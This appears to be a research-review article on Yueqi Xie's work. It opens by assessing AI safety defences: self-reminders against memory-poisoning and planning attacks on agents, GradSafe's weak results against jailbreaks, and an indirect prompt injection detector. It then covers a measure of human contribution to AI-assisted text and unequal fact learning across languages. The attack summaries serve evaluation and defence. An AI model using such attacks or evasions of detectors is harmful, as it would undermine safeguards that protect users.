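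The reminder offers much less protection when a model works as an agent, planning tasks, keeping notes and using tools such as web search. When Mia and colleagues tried an attack that plants harmful material in an agent's memory, the reminder reduced harmful final answers from 17.31% to 5.77%, but the rate of unsafe memory stayed above 93%. Under an attack on the agent's planning, about 90% of plans were unsafe with or without the reminder. An agent can do damage while it carries out a plan, before it writes a final answer, so a defence that improves only the answer may not prevent that damage.

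### Later tests of GradSafe

GradSafe has performed much worse. Another survey, *SoK* by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), tested it against nine jailbreak attacks. The team was also at HKUST, and its corresponding author, Shuai Wang, was on Xie's thesis committee. GradSafe lowered average attack success only from 23.7% to 22.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 64.9% to 63.9% on Vicuna-13B, where 99.5% of the attack prompts got past the detector. Wang and colleagues attributed the Vicuna result to the model's weak safety training, which is consistent with what the GradSafe team had found on Llama-2 without safety training.

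On Llama-3, GradSafe blocked 36% of the attack prompts, but the number of successful attacks hardly fell. Weak safety training does not explain this, since Llama-3 resisted most of the attacks without help. Llama-3 would probably have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. A method that looks for signs of the model's own safety training could plausibly have this weakness, because a good jailbreak may work by not triggering that training.

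Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *SelfGrader*, which proposes a rival detector. On Llama-3-8B, GradSafe lowered average attack success from 9.98% to 9.80%. All six attacks in that comparison also appear in the 2025 survey with the same success rates before any defence, so the two tests probably share prompts and are not independent evidence. GradSafe wrongly flagged only 0.92% of harmless prompts, which suggests a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

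GradSafe also needed about 50 gigabytes of extra graphics memory on Llama-3-8B and ran out of memory on three other models, including Qwen3.5-9B. The self-reminder adds about 40 words to each message.

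## Research on AI and society at Princeton

Self-reminders and GradSafe are defences for AI models. At Princeton, Yueqi Xie also studies the people who use the models, making safety one part of a wider programme on AI and society. She works with Yu Xie, who has long experience with large social surveys. Princeton lists the China Family Panel Studies, which follow thousands of Chinese households over time, among his projects.

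### The two-part programme

Yueqi Xie described her two-part research programme in her statement for the Rising Stars workshop, on MIT's *Yueqi Xie* page. The first part aims to make AI more socially responsible and covers the safety, security and fairness of language models, multimodal models and federated learning. The second part concerns what people know and think about AI, how they use it and what results from that use, and extends to content creation, the labour market and education. She wrote that she had already developed computing infrastructure, survey instruments and experimental designs for this work and hoped to give policymakers evidence.

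Most of her published results belong to the first part. After GradSafe, she contributed to another detector, for indirect prompt injections, described in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It looks for signs of the hidden instructions in a model's internal activity and gradients, and it cut the attack success rate to 0.03% on the benchmark that Yi and Xie had helped to build. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Tinghao Xie, Yueqi Xie and colleagues (2026) found that image-safety classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a test set, and that the failures carried over to deployed systems.

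Xie has published much less on the second part. Of its three areas, only content creation has a published result. None of the papers she lists reports a survey or experiment on AI at work or in education, and none of her 2026 publications covers public attitudes to AI. The gap is not surprising, because surveys are slow to run and publish and she has held the Princeton post for little more than a year.

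### From detecting AI to measuring a person's share

Most research on AI-written text aims to detect it, typically by classifying documents as human-written or AI-written. This works badly for mixed writing. If one student drafts an essay and asks ChatGPT to tidy the sentences, while another gives ChatGPT only the title and submits the result, a detector might flag both essays or neither.

In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) regarded the first kind of essay as the student's own work and the second as mostly not. They wanted to measure how much the student had contributed in the many cases in between. In her thesis abstract, Xie described this as going beyond "binary detection".

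Yueqi Xie was joint first author of "Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation" with Tao Qi of Tsinghua University and Jingwei Yi, her collaborator on the self-reminder. The ten authors also included Yu Xie, three researchers from Microsoft Research Asia, and Ryan Whalen of the University of Hong Kong. The paper came out as a preprint in August 2024 and in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026 (HKU Law, *Ryan Whalen et al on Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, 2026).

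### How the measure works

The calculation uses the probabilities a language model assigns to text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. In information theory, this probability determines how much information the text carries, and less probable text carries more. An event with a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 16 carries four.

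Let $x$ be what the person supplied and $y$ the finished text. The information in the text, without and with knowledge of the person's input, is

$$I(y) = -\log_2 p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log_2 p(y \mid x).$$

The difference between the two is the mutual information, $I(x;y)$, which is the part of the text's information that the input accounts for. Human contribution is its share of the total:

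$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}.$$

If a text carries 200 bits of information and 120 remain once the person's input is known, the input accounts for the other 80, so the person's share is 40%. This is a share of the information, so the person may have written none of the words.

The share is close to 100% when the model repeats a document someone pasted in, because the input makes the output almost certain, and zero when the prompt has no bearing on the output.

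### Tests of the measure

There is no agreed way to determine that a text is, for example, 40% human, so Xie and colleagues could not check their percentages against correct answers. Instead, they created texts with clearly different amounts of human input and checked whether the measure ranked them correctly.

They took 2,000 documents of each of four kinds and reduced each to a summary, a title and a subject, except that the poems had no subject. Language models then wrote new texts from this material. In the condition with the most human input, the model polished the full document. In the others, it worked from the summary, the title or the subject alone.

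| Type of document | Average words in full | Summary | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 533 | 78 | 9 | 4 |
| Abstract of academic paper | 134 | 68 | 10 | 3 |
| Patent abstract | 172 | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| Poem | 208 | 48 | 4 | – |

Llama-3, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 generated the texts. The team calculated scores directly for Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are open models. For every kind of document, typical scores followed the expected order, with polishing highest and the subject alone lowest. Scores for the same condition differed between kinds of document, as they should. A summary is about half as long as an academic paper's abstract but only 15% as long as a news article, so the model has to fill in far more when writing news.

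The team also showed people 1,000 pairs of examples and asked which had more human contribution. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they agreed with the measure 97.4% of the time. The pairs were fairly easy because the team used only those whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most of the disagreements involved gaps under 0.2. The result is good evidence that the measure can rank clearly different cases, but it does not establish that a single score, such as 40%, has a precise meaning.

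In two further experiments, the team changed the output while keeping the person's input nearly the same. When they asked for longer texts from the same title, the person's share fell. It also generally fell as they raised the model's temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Both results follow from the definition, but the second is awkward because two people who type the same prompt can get different scores due to a setting neither chose.

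Commercial chatbots often don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs. The team therefore tried using one model to score another's writing, and the conditions ranked in the same order. This allowed them to use Llama-3 to score real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Requests to edit or rewrite text generally scored higher than requests for help with creative writing. In one example, a user's request to rewrite a supplied story in the second person scored 92.86%.

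### A short prompt with an original idea

The measure is harder to defend when a short prompt contains an original idea. If someone asks for a story about a town where everyone wakes up each morning with a neighbour's memories, the prompt might contain 120 bits of information and the story 1,500. If the same consistent set of probabilities covers both, the prompt can account for at most 120 of those 1,500 bits. The person's share is then no more than 8%, although the story depends entirely on their idea. Someone who pastes in a routine office notice and asks for better grammar could easily score over 90%.

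An unusual idea raises the score a little because it leads to words that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to produce. It therefore accounts for more information than an equally long request for a poem about spring. But the length of the output soon outweighs this effect. When one WildChat user asked for a 50-word description of an animal half elephant and half mouse, the measured human contribution was 16.14%. A 500-word description would probably have scored lower.

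Xie and colleagues partly accept the objection. They acknowledge that "human contribution" can have several meanings and say they measure only the information a person contributes. They leave other meanings, such as the skill of writing an effective prompt, for later research. They also urge caution in copyright cases, because people can make a creative contribution by selecting, editing and arranging what an AI produces. Even if the measure counted a choice as input, selection would score very low, because picking the best of 100 drafts supplies at most seven bits of information.

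This reply supports the formula better than it supports the proposed uses. The team proposes the measure to help judge originality in education, research and creative work, where people usually care about who had the ideas. A high score shows that the output depended heavily on the input, but the input might be unoriginal or not the person's own. A student could have one chatbot write an essay, give it to a second chatbot to polish, and score as well as an honest author. The team answers that the input must be reliable and documented, so a university would need trustworthy records of how students wrote their essays.

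The experiments have a milder form of the same problem. The original datasets did not include summaries, so GPT-3.5 wrote them, and the measure counted them as human input. These summaries condensed documents that the team treated as human work, but the tests never had people summarize their own ideas.

The team also tried to inflate the scores by adding instructions to use rare words or imitate human writing. Neither instruction had much effect, though the researchers warn that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

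### Estimating the share without the prompt

A teacher or editor often has only the finished text. The same text could have come from a three-word prompt or from a request to repeat a complete draft, so they can't tell from the text alone what share of it came from a human. Xie and colleagues instead estimate the smallest human share that could plausibly have produced it.

They reason that a plausible prompt must make the text reasonably likely, which limits how much information can remain once the prompt is known. If that limit is $B$, the minimum human contribution is

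$$\phi_{\min} = \frac{I(y) - B}{I(y)}.$$

For the 200-bit text, a limit of 150 bits would give a minimum of 25%, which is consistent with the true figure of 40%. A 140-bit text would get a negative result, which the authors interpret as little or no necessary human contribution. They chose the limit by experiment, so the exact percentages depend partly on that choice.

The estimates again put the conditions in the expected order. In another test, the team had a model expand 1,000 news articles twice without giving it any real new information. The estimated human share fell in 87.12% of cases after the first expansion and in 94.37% after the second.

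This version brings back some of the weaknesses of an AI detector. It gives low scores to text that a language model can easily predict, and people write predictable text too. Someone who wrote every word of a plain business letter could get a minimum near zero. That would be correct as a minimum, but a teacher could easily misread it as proof that a machine wrote the letter.

### Unequal learning across languages

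Xie's other main study from this period, *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), examines whether language models serve speakers of different languages equally well. Yu Xie and Avila had suggested that generative AI could increase inequality between and within countries. The study cites their paper on the dominance of major languages and tests one way such inequality could arise. Developers regularly add new facts to their models, and the models might learn those facts better in some languages than in others.

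Yueqi Xie was one of three corresponding authors, along with Zhaoya Gong of Peking University and Fangzhao Wu of Microsoft. Chenglong Wang and Wu conceived the study, and Wang ran the experiments. According to the statement of contributions, Xie helped write the manuscript, so the study is weaker evidence of her own methods than the work on human contribution.

The team chose 17 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train language models. The ten "high-resource" languages, such as English, Chinese and Danish, each made up at least 0.1% of the collection. The seven "low-resource" languages were Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Tamil has 86.7 million, more than Italian, but Italian has over 50 times as much text in the collection.

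The team had GPT-4o invent 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future so that the facts would be new. One question was how people would track their health in 2048, and the answer was "Genetic analytics". A second set contained 50 common-sense questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The team translated both sets into the other 16 languages with Google Translate. They then tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, either after training them on the answers or with the answers in the prompt.

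Some of the clearest results came from training GPT-4o-mini:

| Test | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the new facts to reach about 80% accuracy | 3 | 8 |
| Final accuracy | Over 90% | About 80% |
| Accuracy on facts learned in English | 97% when asked in English | 19% when asked in Zulu |
| Accuracy on common-sense questions after one pass through wrong answers | About 40% in English | About 5% in Turkmen |

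The 19% figure matters most for everyday use, because a company might well update its model in English and expect everyone to have access to the new facts. Putting the facts in the prompt generally worked better than training. But false information in the prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on common-sense questions in Zulu from about 80% to 40%, while answers in high-resource languages mostly stayed correct.

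The team also taught the models contradictory facts in two languages, then asked about them in other languages. When the English and Turkmen versions conflicted, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the English version 70.2% of the time on average, although neither version was better supported. Across the 70 pairings of a high-resource language with a low-resource one, the models' answers similarly tended to match the high-resource version.

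Translation could account for part of these gaps. GPT-4o wrote all the questions in English, and a poor translation into Turkmen would make the model look worse at learning Turkmen. Wang and colleagues translated the questions back into English and judged the translation quality to be high, but this check can miss phrasing that a native speaker would find odd. They acknowledge that they tested few models, did not establish what causes the inequalities and had no effective remedy. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed. The study tested models, not their users, so it cannot show how often a Zulu speaker gets a worse answer in practice or how that affects them.
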